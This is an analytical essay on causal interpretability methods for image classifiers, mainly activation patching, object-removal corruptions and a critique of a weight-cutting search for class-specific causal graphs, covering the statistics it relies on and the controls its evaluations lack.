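*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives the example of a vision transformer that counts objects. The clean image contains objects A and B, and the corrupted image is identical except that B is missing. The network answers 2 for the clean image and 1 for the corrupted one. Replacing A's middle-layer activation in the corrupted run with the one from the clean run changes the answer from 1 to 2. Since A looks the same in both images, the change must come from information about B, or about the count,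 that the network had copied to A's position.

### Removing an object from a photograph

Such pairs are easy to make from text. In the sentences used by Li and Janson, the names can change while almost every other word stays the same, which limits spoofing. On those sentences, the optimal constant did 89% as much damage as the counterfactual replacement for the median component. Results with zero, the mean or resampling were much further from the counterfactual result.

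A photograph has no equivalent of a single name in a sentence. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each. A wolf fills many patches and partly covers others along its outline. Painting it grey would leave a wolf-shaped silhouette. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead adds random noise to every visual token, strong enough to bring accuracy down to chance. This removes the evidence for the object along with everything else in the picture, and it gives the later layers inputs unlike those any photograph would produce.

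Segmentation followed by inpainting is more selective. A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to the object, and an inpainting model fills the gap with plausible scenery. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) processed ImageNet this way to improve training by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. Żukowska and colleagues use the emptied backgrounds as corrupted images in their transformer study.

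The procedure starts from the ImageNet label. The segmentation system, Grounded SAM, receives a description such as "a sorrel, a type of horse" and proposes a mask. Repeating the request with more general terms gives up to three masks per image, and an object-removal model fills each one. Six pretrained classifiers then help to choose among the results, using the score

log p_object + log(1 − p_background) + 2 log(1 − |s − 0.1|)

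Here p_object is the average probability the six classifiers assign to the correct class when given only the object on grey, and p_background is the same average for the filled-in background. The last term lowers the score of very large masks, where s is the size of the object relative to the background. Nauen and colleagues keep the mask with the highest score and discard backgrounds that are at least 80% inpainted, about a tenth of the total.

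They checked the masks against boxes people had drawn around the objects. On average, 91.0% of a mask's area lay inside the box, so the masks rarely extend far beyond the object, but a mask that missed the wolf's tail would also score well. A stricter test is the overlap between the drawn boxes and boxes fitted around the masks, which was 76.1%. This lower figure allows for more error in the masks. Even with a perfect mask, shadows and tracks in the snow can remain in the image.

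Keeping the background in the corrupted photograph can hide the network's reliance on it. If the network relies heavily on snow to recognise wolves, an early channel that responds to snow has the same activation, say 3, in both runs. Replacing 3 with 3 gives the channel an effect of zero, however much the wolf score depends on it. Żukowska and colleagues state this openly and regard it as an advantage because it directs the search towards the object, but it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know whether the network uses the background.

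The blind spot matters because classifiers use backgrounds. Nauen and colleagues measured lower accuracy for objects on unusual backgrounds than on typical ones, and training on recombined images narrowed the gap. Their scoring rule may also hide some of this reliance, because it favours masks that leave the background less recognisable as the class. A mask that erased a sled along with the dog next to it could therefore be chosen.

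Replacing the wolf while keeping the snow can hide connections that carry evidence from the snow. Some may still show an effect in deeper layers, where a token at a snowy position may have taken in information about the wolf and so differ between the two runs. A more direct way to reveal these connections is to keep the wolf and replace the snow with another background.

### Removing a signal or inserting it

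The same pair of images can be used for two experiments. Putting corrupted activations into the clean run, which Makou and colleagues call noising, tests whether a signal is necessary. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run, which they call denoising, tests whether it is sufficient.

Removing part of an image and inserting it into an empty one can lead to opposite conclusions about whether that part matters. If a wolf's head and tail are each enough for the label, removing either from the full image leaves the label unchanged, while inserting either into an empty image produces it. If the label requires both, it is lost when either is removed, and inserting only one doesn't produce it.

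Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, use insertion to make attribution maps for vision transformers. They argue that removing patches underestimates evidence that several patches share. Pasting the pixels of one patch into a blank image has a different fault, because the network never builds up the internal evidence that the patch would contribute in its full context. Their method, CAAP, therefore inserts hidden activations:

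1. Run the photograph and a blank white image, and store the activations of both.
2. Choose a patch, and take the photograph's activations for it and its immediate neighbours, a block of three by three patches.
3. Put these into the blank run throughout the first two-thirds of the layers, keeping blank activations everywhere else.
4. Let the network finish, and record the score of the class.
5. Repeat for every patch to build the map.

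The cut-off is at two-thirds because patches of an object increasingly exchange information with one another in the early and middle layers, then take in more of the background in later ones. Inserting a single patch without its neighbours gave the worst maps. The maps predicted the network's behaviour about equally well whether the blank image was white, black, noisy or the average colour.

Izadi and colleagues tested the maps by removing pixels in order of importance and by restoring them in the same order to a blurred image. With a good map, the class score should fall quickly during removal and rise quickly during restoration. They subtracted the average score during removal from the average during restoration, so higher is better. On 500 ImageNet images, CAAP beat the best of nine other methods by about 8 to 11 points on three of four large transformers, such as CLIP-L, where it scored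 41.5 against 31.0. On the fourth, DeiT3-L, it came second, with 33.3 against 35.8.

The comparison with pasting pixels is more informative about the choice of signal. On CLIP-L, the average score during removal was 34.4 for CAAP's maps and 43.9 for maps made by inserting pixels into a blank image. The scores during restoration were almost equal, at 75.9 and 75.3. Inserting activations instead of pixels therefore improved the maps, mainly on the removal test, where a lower score is better.

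CAAP's advantage over a simple pixel method nearly vanished in convolutional networks. On ResNet-50, CAAP scored 49.2, removing pixels from the full image scored 47.5, and inserting pixels into a blank image scored 33.5. Izadi and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks cope less well with unfamiliar inputs, which would make a mostly blank image a poor setting for experiments on them.

A bright patch in a CAAP map marks a place where the network holds evidence for the class, but the pixels that supplied the evidence may lie elsewhere. This is because, by the middle layers, a token contains information from other parts of the picture. In the counting experiment, for example, object A's position carried information about B.

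## Cutting weights layer by layer in a convolutional network

Ahmad and colleagues search for the hidden nodes that a class score depends on by cutting weights one layer at a time, from the output back towards the image. Their search takes a trained network, one class and a set of images of that class. It returns a causal explanatory graph, which lists the nodes in each layer whose signals support the class, and the connections between them.

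### The treatment effect

Take two neighbouring layers. Ahmad and colleagues call a node in the earlier layer a parent, and the nodes it feeds in the later layer its children. The children whose incoming weights the experimenter changes are the targets. If wⱼ stands for the weights from parent j to the targets, the treatment effect on image x is

TEⱼ(x) = ŷ(x, with wⱼ = u₁) − ŷ(x, with wⱼ = u₀)

Here ŷ stands for the logits, u₀ for the trained weights, and u₁ = βwⱼ for the altered ones. All other weights keep their trained values. The search normally sets the factor β to 0, which cuts the connections. Ahmad and colleagues use values between 0 and 1 only to check whether a weaker intervention produces the same graph.

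In a convolutional layer, cutting the connection between a parent channel and a target channel sets the filter between them to zero. This removes the parent's contribution to the target everywhere in the image, so the result shows whether the target uses the parent's pattern, but not where in the image the pattern matters.

Zero may not be a neutral value here either. In a ResNet, batch normalisation follows each convolution and, after training, subtracts a stored average from each channel. This average includes the parent's usual contribution. If a parent normally adds 3 to a target, cutting the connection leaves the target 3 below its usual level on an average image, and part of the measured effect can come from that shift.

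### Searching for the digit 3

Ahmad and colleagues explain the search on LeNet, a small network for recognising handwritten digits. In its usual form, LeNet has two convolutional layers with 6 and 16 channels, then two fully connected layers with 120 and 84 units, and finally ten logits, one for each digit. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For the digit 3, the search proceeds as follows:

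1. Collect images of a 3 that the network classifies correctly.
2. For each of the 84 units in the last hidden layer, cut its weight to logit 3, run all the images, record the change in logit 3, and restore the weight.
3. Keep the units whose removal significantly lowers logit 3, and make them the targets for the layer before.
4. For each of the 120 units in that layer, cut all its weights to the targets at once, and test the change in logit 3 again.
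5. Repeat this for the 16 channels of the second convolutional layer and then for the 6 channels of the first.

The paper's supplement shows the graphs for the digits 3 and 8. The last column below gives the number of nodes that appear in both graphs.

| Layer | Nodes | Kept for 3 | Kept for 8 | Kept for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 84 | 13 | 14 | 5 |
| First fully connected layer | 120 | 8 | 12 | 3 |
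| Second convolutional layer | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| First convolutional layer | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two digits depend on the same three channels in the first layer but mostly on different units near the output. This is what one would expect if early layers detect strokes that many digits share.

The search sorts the nodes of each layer into three groups. A node is necessary if cutting its weights to the targets significantly lowers the class logit, and harmful if cutting them significantly raises it. All other nodes are neutral. Only necessary nodes become targets. The algorithm stores harmful nodes in a separate list, which Ahmad and colleagues later use to try to repair wrong predictions.

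The test does not fully justify the names "necessary" and "harmful". Removing a "necessary" node lowers the average score, but the network may still recognise every 3. A "harmful" node lowers the score for 3 on images of a 3, but it may also stop the network from mistaking an 8 for a 3.

Grouping the cuts reduces the number of interventions needed for LeNet from about 12,000, one for each connection to the next layer, to 226, one for each hidden node. However, below the last hidden layer, the experimenter measures only the combined effect of a parent's connections to all the targets. The graph shows each of these connections as a separate line, even though the experimenter hasn't tested them individually.

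Ahmad and colleagues timed the search for one class with 100 images on a single Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. The search took 23 seconds for LeNet on MNIST. For networks trained on ImageNet, it took 19 minutes for the smallest version of ConvNeXt (a modernised convolutional design), 35 minutes for ResNet-18, 44 minutes for MobileNetV2 (a network light enough for phones), and 2 hours and 54 minutes for a version of ResNet-50. At the ResNet-50 rate, computing graphs for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take one card about four months.

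To save time on ConvNeXt, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50, they also skipped the 10% of weights in each layer whose size was closest to the layer's average. They reasoned that such weights are probably similar to one another. But two filters of the same overall size can respond to quite different patterns, so this shortcut could miss a node that matters.

### One test by hand

Suppose a unit in LeNet's last hidden layer has a weight of 0.5 to logit 3, and activations of 2, 3, 4 and 3 on four images of the digit 3. Its contributions to the logit are 1, 1.5, 2 and 1.5. Cutting the weight removes these contributions, so the treatment effects are −1, −1.5, −2 and −1.5, with a mean of −1.5.

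The average effect might differ on other images of a 3. To allow for this, a t-test compares the mean with its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the effects divided by the square root of the number of images:

t = −1.5 / (0.408 / √4) ≈ −7.3

With four images, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires t to be below −3.18 or above 3.18. The effect is therefore significant, with a p-value of about 0.005, and the unit counts as necessary. The test is two-sided because the search must detect rises in the logit, as well as drops, to find harmful nodes.

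The 2023 preprint by Ahmad and colleagues uses a z-test instead, which takes its threshold, 1.96, from the normal distribution. They justify this by the large number of images in the training sets. The version published in 2024 uses the t-test, which accounts for estimating the standard deviation from a limited sample. The t-test is the better choice, although the difference is small unless there are very few images. The t-test's threshold is 2.06 for 25 images and 1.98 for 100.

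A second unit with the same weight might have activations of 12, 0, 0 and 0. Cutting it would change the logit by −6, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is again −1.5, but the effects vary so much that t is only −1, with a p-value of about 0.39. The search would classify this unit as neutral, even though it adds 6 to the score of one image. The unit might respond to an unusual way of writing a 3. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, warns against treating a large p-value as evidence that there is no effect.

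### Significance and size

If the weight of the first unit is changed from 0.5 to 0.001, the effects become −0.002, −0.003, −0.004 and −0.003. Both the mean and the standard deviation are 500 times smaller, so t is still −7.3. The search would label this unit necessary as well, though cutting it does not visibly change the score.

The same thing happens throughout the last hidden layer, because a cut there changes the logit by exactly −wa, where w is the weight and a the activation. The size of the weight cancels out:

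t = −(sign of w) × √n × (mean of a) / (standard deviation of a)

Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a unit passes the test if it is active reliably enough on images of the class, and the sign of its weight determines whether it counts as necessary or harmful. This is a weak standard, because a unit that is equally active on four of 100 images and inactive on the rest reaches a |t| of about 2.03, just enough to be significant. Interventions were meant to separate a unit's effect from its activity, but in this layer the significance test mostly measures activity.

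The cancellation doesn't happen in earlier layers, where the signal passes through further non-linear steps and a cut can raise the logit on one image and lower it on another. Significance still depends on the number of images, because, as Wasserstein and Lazar point out, even a tiny effect produces a small p-value if the sample is large enough. Almost any cut in a trained network has some average effect, so a search with more images will tend to return a larger graph.

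A confidence interval would show the difference between the two weights. The 95% interval for the average effect runs from about −2.15 to −0.85 for the unit with a weight of 0.5, and from about −0.0043 to −0.0017 for the unit with a weight of 0.001. An experimenter could then keep only nodes whose effect exceeds some minimum, such as 1% of the class logit. Ahmad and colleagues rank the nodes by effect when they evaluate a finished graph, but during the search even a unit with a negligible effect becomes a target.

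There is some doubt about which test they ran. The main paper defines each node's effect over the images of a class, which suggests the calculation above. The supplement instead mentions the mean and variance "over all possible changes in one subgraph", where a subgraph is two neighbouring layers and their connections. This could mean comparing each node's average effect with those of all the other nodes in its layer. If those averages had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an effect of −1.5 would stand out, at three standard deviations from the mean, but an effect of −0.003 would not.

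The LeNet graph seems to fit this second reading better. It keeps only 13 of 84 units in the last hidden layer, whereas the test over images would keep nearly every reasonably active unit with a positive weight to logit 3. But many units may be inactive on images of a 3, so the small number isn't conclusive. Comparing nodes with their neighbours would screen out negligible effects, but it would fail in a layer where all nodes matter equally, since none would stand out.

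### What the p-value does not give

Ahmad and colleagues write the condition for keeping a node, their equation 1, as

P{TE = 0} < α

with α = 0.05. Read literally, this requires the probability that the effect is zero to be below 5%. A p-value is a different quantity. It is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the average effect were zero. A correct version of the condition would be

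P(|T| ≥ |t|, if the average effect is 0) < α

where t is the observed value and T is the value one would get from a fresh sample of images.

The probability that a channel with no average effect passes the test can be very different from the probability that a channel that passes has no average effect. Suppose a layer has 512 channels, as the last stage of ResNet-18 does. Cutting each of 20 channels changes the class logit on average, and the test detects all 20. The other 492 have no average effect, but about 5% of them, or 25, will pass the test by chance. The search then finds about 45 channels, and more than half have no average effect, even though every one has a p-value below 0.05.

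If none of the 512 channels had a real effect, the test would still find about 26. Because the test is two-sided, roughly 13 of these would appear necessary and 13 harmful. Each channel that falsely appears necessary becomes a target, and the experimenter then selects channels in the previous layer partly for their influence on it.

### Correcting for many tests

The published method applies the same 5% threshold to every node, but the usual practice with many tests is to use a stricter one. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive in the layer at or below 5%. For 512 channels, this gives a threshold of about 0.0001. The unit in the four-image example has a p-value of 0.005, so it would need more images to pass.

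The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the selected nodes to a level α, for example 5%. The experimenter sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times α/m, and keeps its node and all those ranked before it.

*Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* gives an example with ten genes. The four smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.001, 0.006 and 0.03, so all four genes pass at the 5% level. Bonferroni lowers the threshold to 0.005 and keeps two. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the four values with 0.005, 0.01, 0.015 and 0.02, and keeps three.

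*Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* stresses that any such correction makes it harder to detect real effects with the same number of images. This is unusually harmful in a layer-by-layer search, because if the correction removes a real target, the search can also miss the parents that act through it. Benjamini–Hochberg, applied separately to each layer, therefore seems a better choice than Bonferroni. Using more images also reduces the problem, provided a minimum effect size keeps out negligible nodes.

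*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it included many tests with no correction for their number. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. Without a correction, some of the model's internal signals correlated significantly with whether film reviews were positive or negative.

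A correction should remove those correlations, but it can't remove every misleading result from a random network. If LeNet's weights were random, its hidden units would still send signals to logit 3, so cutting them would still change it. These effects are real, and many would be consistent across images, so the search would return a graph of "necessary" nodes even though the network had learned nothing.

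As a remedy, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and checking whether the trained one gives a stronger result. For the weight-cutting search, one could compare the size of the largest effects, or the share of the logit that the necessary nodes account for. With 20 randomised copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. At the running times above, 20 extra searches for one class would take about eight minutes on LeNet and 58 hours on ResNet-50.

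### Reading a heat map off the graph

The graph describes a class, but it can also help explain the prediction for a single image. For each node i in the graph, Ahmad and colleagues compute an attribution from its selected parents, using their equation 3:

sᵢ = (1/J) × Σⱼ f(wⱼᵢ, aⱼ)

J is the number of parents of node i in the graph, aⱼ is the activation of parent j on the image, and wⱼᵢ is the weight or filter connecting parent j to node i. In a fully connected layer, f multiplies the activation by the weight. In a convolutional layer, f applies the filter to the parent's channel to produce a map, and the formula averages these maps over the parents.

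Enlarging the result to the size of the image gives a heat map for one node. To compare their method with ordinary attribution maps, Ahmad and colleagues combine the maps of all the necessary nodes in the last convolutional layer. They also map single connections, using the filter with the largest causal effect and marking the point where it responds most strongly. For the white wolf labelled as a Malamute, the two strongest maps highlighted the top of the head and the body.

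These maps don't show exactly what the network computes, because equation 3 leaves out parents that the search did not select. Suppose that at one position two selected parents contribute 4 and 2 to a node, while an unselected parent contributes −5. The node receives a total of 1, so its activation there may be weak. Equation 3 omits the −5 and gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3, which makes the position look bright. Ahmad and colleagues see omitting such signals as an advantage because it makes the map less noisy, but it can also hide evidence against the class, which might help explain why the network was unsure.

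Equation 3 also contains no treatment effect. The interventions determine which nodes and connections contribute to a map, but the map's brightness depends only on the weights and activations. A node that changes the class logit by 0.003 could therefore produce as bright a map as one that changes it by 3. The maps are coarse, too, because neighbouring positions in ResNet-18's last convolutional layers are 32 pixels apart in the photograph.

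### Signals that the search misses

LeNet has no skip connections, so a signal can reach the output only through the weights of each successive layer. In a ResNet, a signal can also take a skip connection, which usually has no weights for the factor β to multiply. He and colleagues describe these connections as "never closed", unlike those in earlier designs, which could close.

A channel might raise the wolf logit by 1 through the next block's convolutions and by 3 through the skip connection and the layers after it. If these effects are additive, removing the channel lowers the logit by 4. Cutting only its weights into the block's convolutions lowers the logit by 1, so this intervention misses three-quarters of the channel's effect.

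Cutting every convolution in one of ResNet-18's eight blocks would still leave 128 of the network's 256 routes intact, by Veit and colleagues' count. In blocks where the number of channels grows, many versions of ResNet place a small convolution on the skip connection, and the experimenter can cut its weights. In the other blocks, the skip connection copies the signal without using weights, so the experimenter would have to scale the signal itself.

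The choice of targets creates another gap, which affects LeNet as well. Suppose that T₁ is a unit that supports the digit 3, and T₂ is a unit that responds to closed loops and counts against it. A parent P responds to the open left side of a 3 and suppresses the loop detector:

T₂ = ReLU(5 − 2P), logit 3 = T₁ − T₂

On an image with P = 2 and T₁ = 6, T₂ is 1 and the logit is 5. Cutting the weight from T₂ raises the logit by 1, so the search classes T₂ as harmful and doesn't make it a target. P has no connection to T₁, so the search has no weight from P to cut and never adds P to the graph. Yet removing P would raise T₂ to 5 and lower the logit from 5 to 1. The search would therefore miss P, the unit that detects the gap distinguishing a 3 from an 8.

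A parent can also act through many neutral nodes, each with too small an effect to pass the test. In some networks, the rule excludes nodes without testing them. MobileNetV2 has layers in which each channel feeds only one channel of the next layer, so the search can't test a parent unless it has selected that one child.

Ahmad and colleagues restrict the search to selected targets partly to save computation, because testing every connection would be too slow in a large network. But cutting all of a parent's outgoing weights at once would take no more runs than cutting only its weights to the targets, since both need one intervention per parent. In the example, cutting them all would reveal the effect of P. It would also combine opposing effects into one number, which cutting only the weights to the targets avoids. An experimenter with twice the time could run both and look more closely at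 the nodes where the results disagree. Neither version would reliably find nodes that compensate for each other's removal, because both remove only one parent at a time.

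## What the tests of the weight-cutting method show

Ahmad and colleagues ran five experiments on their method. Three concern the graphs: repeating the search with weaker cuts, masking the selected nodes, and masking the harmful nodes to repair predictions. The other two measure how steady the heat maps are under noise and how well they locate the image regions that matter.

The networks were LeNet, ResNet-18, a version of ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and the smallest ConvNeXt. LeNet classified MNIST digits, and the other four classified ImageNet photographs. Ahmad and colleagues also adapted the larger networks to CIFAR-10, but they show map scores on that dataset only for ResNet-18.

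The researchers split each set of validation images in two, searched for the graphs on one part and tested them on the other, so a graph can't do well merely by fitting the images used to find it. But the ImageNet tests are small. The validation set has 50 images per class, so an even split would leave 25 for testing, and one image would change the accuracy on its class by 4 percentage points. Averaging over ten classes, as the researchers usually do, makes the results steadier.

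### Repeating the search with weaker cuts

The main search sets β to 0. To test whether the graph depends on that choice, Ahmad and colleagues repeated the search 1,000 times with other values. They raised a central value b from 0.01 to 0.5, changing it every ten runs, and drew β at random from within 0.01 of b. Of the nodes that appeared in at least one run, 98% to 100% appeared in every run.

This count is strict because it leaves out the nodes that no run selected, and including them would have raised the agreement further. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the signals in the graphs are trustworthy and that the strength of the cut hardly matters. The second conclusion is correct, but much of it follows from arithmetic and would hold for almost any network.

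In the last hidden layer, a unit with activation a and weight w adds wa to the class logit. Multiplying the weight by β changes the logit by

TE = βwa − wa = (β − 1)wa

Across the images, the mean of this effect is (β − 1)w times the mean activation, and its standard deviation is (1 − β)|w| times the standard deviation of the activation. β therefore cancels out of t, just as the size of the weight did. In the four-image example, halving the weight instead of cutting it gives effects of −0.5, −0.75, −1 and −0.75, and t is still −7.3. Reducing the weight by only 1% would give the same t. If every run uses the same images, the search must therefore return the same nodes in this layer all 1,000 times. This also holds if the test compares each node with the others in its layer, because a common β shrinks all their effects by the same factor.

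In earlier layers, the signal still has to pass through other ReLUs. On a given image, the change in the logit stays proportional to 1 − β as long as none of these ReLUs switches between zero and a positive value. When one switches, t changes, but often not enough to matter. Suppose a parent P affects the logit only through the target T = ReLU(P − 1), which adds directly to the logit, and P is 4, 4, 2 and 2 on four images.

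| Weight from P to T | Effects on the logit | t |
|---|---|---|
| Cut (β = 0) | −3, −3, −1, −1 | −3.5 |
| Halved (β = 0.5) | −2, −2, −1, −1 | −5.2 |

Both values pass the threshold of 3.18 for four images, and the weaker cut happens to give the clearer result. ConvNeXt uses a smooth function instead of the ReLU, so its effects are only roughly proportional even for small changes.

The experiment gives some evidence about the earlier layers, since halving the signal should have removed some nodes there if many had passed the test only because a full cut pushed the network into an unnatural state. But it can't identify nodes that passed by chance. In the earlier 512-channel example, about 25 of the 45 selected channels had no average effect on the class logit. Rerunning the search on the same images with a different β would select nearly all of those 25 again, so they would count as perfectly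 repeatable. Rerunning it on new images would leave most of them out.

### Stability of the maps under noise

If noise too faint to affect the prediction changes a heat map completely, it is hard to trust the map. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure of this called the local Lipschitz estimate:

L(x) = the largest value of ‖s(x) − s(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over images x′ close to x

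Here s(x) is the map for image x, and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance over all pixels. A lower value means a steadier map.

Ahmad and colleagues made each x′ by adding random noise with a mean and spread of 0.1 to the image, and took the largest ratio over ten runs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a noisy copy is typically a distance of about 4 from the original. If the map moves by 2, L is 0.5.

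This test is milder than the original because ten random draws are unlikely to find the most damaging x′. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for it with an optimiser, using up to 200 evaluations per image for most methods. For one photograph, they found an almost identical copy with a very different gradient map, although a ResNet gave both images nearly the same probability of "bull mastiff" (0.7308 for the photograph and 0.7307 for the copy).

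Ahmad and colleagues compared the maps from the causal graphs with seven other methods on the small datasets and eight on ImageNet. The maps from the causal graphs had the lowest average L and the lowest variance in every comparison.

A low L doesn't make a map informative, though. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that a constant explanation gets the best possible score on any measure of this kind. For example, a method that returned the same grey square for every picture would score zero.

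Although the causal maps vary, the search fixes the graph for each class before the test begins, so noise in an image can't change which nodes contribute to its map. Gradient methods instead recompute the importance of every pixel for each noisy copy. The formula for the causal maps also sums activations over a small area and averages over the selected parents, which cancels some of the noise. Enlarging a coarse map to the size of the image then makes neighbouring pixels nearly equal.

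Much of the advantage may therefore come from how the map is built rather than from the interventions. Grad-CAM, a popular method that also builds its maps from a late convolutional layer, would have been a closer comparison, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't test it. They could also have applied their formula to randomly chosen nodes. If those maps were just as steady, the steadiness would not be due to the search.

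L also depends on the scale of the map. Dividing every value in a map by 100 divides L by 100, although the picture looks the same after adjusting the colours. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) avoids this by measuring the change relative to the map's own values. Ahmad and colleagues don't say whether they put all the maps on a common scale before computing L. The axis of their ImageNet plot covers seven powers of ten, so differences in scale could explain part of the gap.

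How steady a map should be is also debatable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether we should expect a robust explanation of a network that isn't robust. They suggest that someone who wants to understand the objects in the pictures needs an explanation that ignores unstable details, whereas someone debugging the network may want to see those details. Ahmad and colleagues intend their method for debugging. If faint noise changes a network's classification from "white wolf" to "Malamute", a developer needs to see what changed, and a map that stays the same would hide it.

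### Removing regions of the image

A map can be steady and still highlight the wrong places. To test for this, Ahmad and colleagues used a measure called iterative removal of features, from Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image into segments of similar colour and texture.
2. Rank the segments by the average value of the map inside them.
3. Replace the segments with a flat colour, starting with the highest-ranked, and record the probability of the class after each step.
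4. Divide these probabilities by the original one, plot them, and measure the area above the curve.

If the map ranks the important regions highest, the probability falls early and the area above the curve is large. Suppose an image has four segments and the probability, as a share of the original, goes from 1 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The area above the curve is 69% of the whole. With a worse ranking, the probability might go from 1 to 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, for a score of 49%.

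On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the causal maps scored about as well on faithfulness as Excitation Backprop, which passes a share of the class score back from layer to layer, and better than the other methods. On ImageNet, all the methods scored about the same on faithfulness. Ahmad and colleagues describe theirs as the only method to combine the highest stability with the highest faithfulness, but on ImageNet only the stability score supports that claim.

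A score of 69% means little unless we know what a map made without any information about the network would get. Rieger and Hansen included two such maps in their own experiments. One ranked the segments at random, and the other used a Sobel filter, which finds edges in the picture. The table gives both maps' scores on three ImageNet networks.

| Source of the ranking | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | Xception |
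|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.5 | 68.4 | 50.1 |
| Sobel edge filter | 75.6 | 79.6 | 68.3 |
| Plain gradients | 76.2 | 81.4 | 72.6 |
| Gradients averaged over noisy copies | 77.5 | 83.9 | 75.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 78.5 | 86.1 | 73.5 |

On ResNet-50, the edge filter scored within 3 points of the best method. On a network for diagnosing skin diseases, it scored 30.3, better than plain gradients at 25.7. Ahmad and colleagues report neither baseline, so their results show that the causal maps find relevant regions about as well as established methods, but not how much better any of these methods is than an edge filter.

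One can't use the baselines in the table either, because the two teams removed regions differently. Rieger and Hansen filled each segment with the dataset's average colour. Ahmad and colleagues seem to have used the segment's own average, which would leave a white wolf as a set of white patches and remove less of the evidence.

The missing baselines matter even more when comparing networks, because some networks lose the class sooner than others when parts of the picture disappear, whatever the order. In the table, a random ranking scores 18 points higher on VGG19 than on Xception. Rieger and Hansen also found that less accurate networks tended to score higher. This makes the score a doubtful measure of trustworthiness, though Ahmad and colleagues take it as a sign that ConvNeXt is more trustworthy than standard convolutional networks.

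The supplement adds some examples without scores. Ahmad and colleagues used the graph of the correct class to map images that the network classified correctly and others that it misclassified, such as a white wolf that ResNet-18 labelled as a lion and a house finch that it labelled as a carousel. The strongest responses fell on different parts of the animal when the network was right but gathered in one region when it was wrong, which they attribute to the distracting class. This pattern could help to flag mistakes if it held generally, but they show only a few chosen images and don't count how often it occurs.

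### Masking the necessary nodes

Neither map test examines the graph itself, because both use only the maps from one layer. For a more direct test, Ahmad and colleagues ranked the connections in each layer of a class's graph by the size of their effects. They then masked the top few per cent of the necessary nodes (their "critical neurons") in every layer and measured accuracy on that class.

Masking less than 20% of the critical neurons sharply reduced accuracy, averaged over ten classes, in all four ImageNet networks. The drop was steepest in the two smaller networks, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2. Masking half of the critical neurons removed, on average, at most 3.8% of all the neurons in a network. A full graph of critical neurons therefore contains at most about 7.6% of a network's neurons on average, and a fifth of the graph contains at most about 1.5%.

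Some drop was to be expected, because the search selects nodes whose removal lowers the class logit. But the experiment also uses new images, removes many nodes at once instead of one at a time, and measures accuracy instead of the logit. The selected nodes evidently carry information that the network needs, and the rest of the network doesn't make up for their loss.

It is less clear that these nodes matter more than others. Removing 1.5% of the neurons from every layer at once might do serious damage whichever ones are removed. Masking the same number of randomly chosen nodes in each layer would test this, but neither the paper by Ahmad and colleagues nor its supplement includes this control.

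*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) shows how much the control adds. It scored each of the 17,216 filters in the Inception-v3 network by its average contribution to accuracy across many versions of the network with other filters removed. Removing the ten highest-scoring filters lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect, which shows that the top-ranked filters were unusual. This result can't replace the missing control for the weight-cutting method, because 20 filters are only about 0.1% of the network's filters.

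A second control would measure how masking one class's graph affects the other classes. The graphs for the digits 3 and 8 contain the same three channels in LeNet's first layer, and masking those would presumably harm recognition of both digits. ImageNet classes may share early channels in the same way. An experimenter who masks the "wolf" graph and tests only wolf images can't tell whether the network has lost its ability to recognise wolves specifically or to classify images in general.

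Ghorbani and Zou handled this by first excluding the 20% of filters that mattered most for overall accuracy, then ranking the rest for a single class. For each of four classes, including "zebra" and "carousel", removing the top 40 filters ruined the network's ability to recognise that class but left its overall accuracy intact. Removing just 20 reduced accuracy on "carousel" to 8%.

They also tried ranking the filters by how much damage removing each one alone causes, which is close to what the weight-cutting search does, and found it less effective. Ahmad and colleagues object that Neuron Shapley needs too much computation and often gives poorer results, but they don't compare the two methods in an experiment. The comparison would be useful because their search is much simpler and might find a similar set of nodes.

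### Repairing predictions

Ahmad and colleagues propose masking the harmful nodes to correct a network's mistakes without retraining it. Masking means either setting the nodes to zero or cutting only their connections to the critical nodes in the next layer. They tried this on LeNet for all ten digits and on the four ImageNet networks for ten kinds of animal, and report that accuracy on the class improved. They plot the gains as curves but don't give numbers.

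Raising accuracy on one class is easy if accuracy on the others is ignored. Adding 100 to logit 3 on every image would make LeNet recognise every 3, but it would also make it classify every other digit as a 3. Masking harmful nodes is subtler but also biases the network towards the class, because the search selects nodes that lower the class logit on images of that class, without checking their effect on other images.

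Masking the loop detector T₂ from the previous section can cause an error. In that example, logit 3 was T₁ − T₂, and the search classed T₂ as harmful. On an 8, whose left side is closed, T₂ is 5. Suppose that T₁ is 6, because the right-hand curves look like those of a 3, and that logit 8 is 4. In the intact network, logit 3 is 1, so the network classifies the image as an 8. With T₂ masked, logit 3 rises to 6 and the network classifies the 8 as a 3.

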